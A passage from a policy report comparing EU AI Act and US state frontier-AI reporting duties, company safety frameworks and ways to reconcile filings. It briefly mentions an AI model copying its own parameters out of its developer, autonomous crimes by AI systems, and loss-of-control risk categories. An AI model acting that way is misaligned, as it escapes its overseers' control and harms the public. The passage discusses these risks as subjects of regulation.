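If the model used only 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer would still have to make the EU filings but not the state ones. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, encourages developers to report critical incidents with models below its threshold but does not require them to. Most models above the EU threshold are also too small to require the state filings. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three above that, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

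### Which content can be reused

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks, so the same work can support several filings.

| Content | Where one version can serve | What must change or stay separate |
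|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | Model Report, state transparency report, briefings for AISI and CAISI | The AI Office needs all relevant results, with samples; the public version can be a summary |
| Safeguards | The same documents | Known weaknesses stay out of the public version |
| Security | EU and state frameworks | The Code also requires a stated goal that covers, at least, non-state attackers and insiders |
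| Timeline of an incident | Every incident report | Each authority has its own test of what is reportable |
| Legal definitions of risk | Largely shared among the three US states | The EU has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage |
| Manipulation of people and harm to fundamental rights | EU filings only | The state laws do not cover these as catastrophic risks |
| Training-content summary and copyright policy | EU filings only | No counterpart in the state frontier laws |
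| Results of classified tests | Recipients with US clearance | The company may be unable to send them to the AI Office or AISI |

Companies can also reuse some of their testing arrangements. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code's evaluators may need the model's chain of thought, the results of earlier tests and a version of the model with minimal safeguards. AISI and CAISI have asked for much the same material, so a company can prepare one secure set-up for all of them.

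The legal definitions are harder to reconcile. If tests showed that a model could run a campaign of false messages large enough to swing an election, without anyone being hurt, the company would have to assess this as a systemic risk in the EU, but the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it. Conversely, California's law lists autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft by an AI system as a separate risk, while the Code has no such category.

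The rules are most alike on security, but companies can easily overlook that the Code counts a model that copies its own parameters out of the company as an insider threat. A security plan that covers only hackers and disloyal staff would need a section on this.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller Framework it must give the EU AI Office. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers both laws' terms and includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as an example. It puts crimes that a model commits autonomously, which California's law covers, under "loss of control" in the EU Code of Practice. One record of the model's assessment serves as both the EU Model Report and the Californian transparency report.

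Some duties still apply in only one place. OpenAI promises to consider updating the report every six months only for models subject to the AI Act. Its American company is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland, whose board oversees systemic risk, is the provider under EU law.

The merger is least complete for harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers each for cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and gives no tiers for it, although the Code requires measurable ones. The unredacted Framework may contain them, but outsiders can't check.

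Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covered cyber-attacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* had added harmful manipulation to these risks. California does not require developers to assess harmful manipulation, so the most likely reason for the addition is the EU Code.

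Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has different thresholds. They cover AI that automates research, such as research into AI itself, which neither California's list nor the Code's names as a separate risk, but not cyber-attacks, which the compliance document covers. Both documents are therefore needed to see everything Anthropic has promised.

Google has kept to a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It covers weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and, as one category, AI research and models that pursue unintended goals. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it defines a critical level of capability for manipulation.

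| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public document for legal duties | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Separate voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Treatment of harmful manipulation | Named, with no public tiers | Added by July 2026 | Named, with a critical capability level |

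Google's framework allows the company to consider what other available models can already do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office restricted such "marginal risk" arguments three months after Google published this version, so Google may have to give the Office stronger evidence than the framework suggests.

Google aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It does not say which authorities it would inform or how soon. A Model Report is due even for models the provider considers safe, so Google must have other procedures for its EU filings.

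California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a legal reason to keep voluntary promises in a separate document, where they may not carry that risk. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog claimed in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it later published the separate governance document.

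In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, considers separate documents unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's choice of a single one. The researcher also criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release. A single document exposes more of a company's promises to enforcement, but it may also encourage the company to make them vague. I think separate documents are defensible if each one states clearly which promises a regulator can enforce.

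### Five methods of reconciliation

Companies can map their own documents to several laws without anyone's permission. The other methods depend on governments to varying degrees.

| Method | Legal change needed | Where it is already used |
|---|---|---|
| One internal framework mapped to several laws | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Common form | None where authorities can design their own forms; an amendment where a statute fixes the contents | The EU's form for serious incidents with models; the G7's voluntary questionnaire |
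| Equivalence | A law or regulation that recognises the other authority's rule | EU rules for financial firms; California's clause on federal rules, if the state designates any |
| Reliance on another body's test | None if an authority only considers the result; legislation if it must accept it | Outside evaluators' reports in the EU's Model Reports |
| Single point of entry | A law that names the recipient and says who may see the reports | The AI Office, for model providers across the EU |

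Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code. METR later revised it to cover SB 53. Starting with the stricter EU text saves work, because it is usually easier to cut what California doesn't require than to add what the EU does.

A common form requires authorities to agree on which facts they all need, such as dates, the model involved and the harm. The OECD has developed a Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align the AI Act's incident reports with it wherever possible. But that guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan. It does not cover the incidents that providers of the most capable models must report to the AI Office under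 Article 55, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

The EU's rules for banks show how equivalence can work. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they must also report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights. For example, the DORA report is enough if a bank's lending system breaks down, but the bank must also report under the AI Act if the system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.

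This rule removes the duplicate report but still requires the information that the first authority would not ask for. According to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), the 2026 amendments to the AI Act take a similar approach to products such as medical devices and machinery. They allow the Act's requirements to be limited where equivalent product-safety rules already apply.

Both examples operate within EU law. A report to California or CAISI does not fulfil a provider's duty under Article 55, which names the AI Office as the recipient. Changing that would probably require amending the Act, and EU lawmakers would want to know who enforces the foreign rule.

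A body that relies on another's test avoids the most demanding work, since a good evaluation takes specialists and weeks of access. This is safe only if the first body tested the version that the second needs to assess, with the same safeguards. Any weaknesses in the first body's testing also affect the second. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, makes a related criticism of a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time. If the AI Office depended on the same evaluation, a staff shortage at CAISI would leave the AI Office without a result too.

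### The lesson from cyber incidents

Companies have had to report cyber incidents to several authorities for years. In the EU, a single attack can trigger reporting duties under the NIS2 Directive on network security, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act and other laws. The Commission therefore proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, on the principle of "report once, share many", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

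The portal would have simplified submitting reports more than deciding which ones were required. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that existing thresholds, deadlines and recipients would stay the same. A hacked hospital could have reported through one website, but its lawyers would still have had to work out which laws applied and when each report was due.

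Six countries, including France and Germany, objected that a single portal was the wrong way to deal with differing rules. Their alternative, according to one member state's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), was an information point for companies and more uniform notification rules. ENISA would have had 18 months to develop the portal, according to a presentation to the Council of the EU.

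On 21 October 2026 the member states largely adopted the six countries' approach. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that each country would have its own entry point, supported by an EU information point. Companies would have 96 hours to report a personal data breach, up from the GDPR's 72. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, so the law may still change, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains.

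In 2022, the US Congress passed a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute expects similar trouble defining "critical safety incident" in AI law.

The lesson for AI is that regulators should agree on definitions before building a shared portal. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion, while California decided that the event did not meet its threshold. A shared portal would not have resolved that disagreement. The US and the EU also seem unlikely to share a portal when EU governments, which already share a legal system, prefer to receive reports nationally.

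### What duplication costs

Public evidence on the burden of AI reporting consists mostly of complaints, without figures for hours or money. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns of "layered and evolving compliance obligations" from federal, state and international bodies. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes how overlapping EU cyber rules add to the stress of the first hours and days after an attack. Both publishers are law firms that sell help with these problems, so they have a commercial interest in emphasizing them, but the problems may still be real.

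Industry has asked for AI incidents to be included in the EU's plans to simplify cyber reporting. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the Commission's proposed portal did not include them, and *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for the portal to cover the AI Act.

The duplication looks modest for routine documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code with companies' existing policies and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years.

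The release calendar supports this. The company's safety framework and its report on the model each have an EU and a state version, and one team can prepare both. Most of the other entries go to a single recipient and don't duplicate other reports. The reporting burden is probably heaviest after an incident, when the engineers who know what happened also have to stop it.

### One report or several

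Besides saving time, a single report would give authorities the same facts and prevent a company from describing an event as minor to one government and grave to another. Anthropic wants a federal transparency law to make requirements consistent across the United States. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes one American body for frontier AI, which would set standards and receive annual reports from independent auditors. Either plan could reduce the number of American bodies that receive reports, but the company in the example would still file with the AI Office.

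The main disadvantage of a single report is that the laws require different information. A report based on California's rules would omit thefts of model parameters in which nobody was hurt, and one based on the EU's rules might omit the regular summaries of risks from internal use that California requires.

Separate tests are also valuable because evaluators miss things. If two teams each find 60% of a model's serious flaws using independent methods, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the second team repeats the first team's tests, the total stays close to 60%. Testing the same model twice is therefore worthwhile when the bodies look for different failures, as AISI and the AI Office largely do. Sending the same company-written assessment to three offices adds much less.

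Some evidence also supports the fear that a shared standard would sink to the level of the weakest one. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support the "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough. Lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before finalizing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

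Illinois required annual independent audits the following year. It could not have done so if Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted standard in 2025. The floor preemption that Trahan proposes would have allowed the audit requirement.

The best compromise is probably for the bodies to share facts but make their own judgements. A common incident form could contain the timeline, the model's name, the harm and the steps taken, with a short annex for each law. Officials would still decide whether the event was reportable, and evaluators would still run their own tests. The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services could start by matching the fields on their existing forms, which probably wouldn't require a new law.
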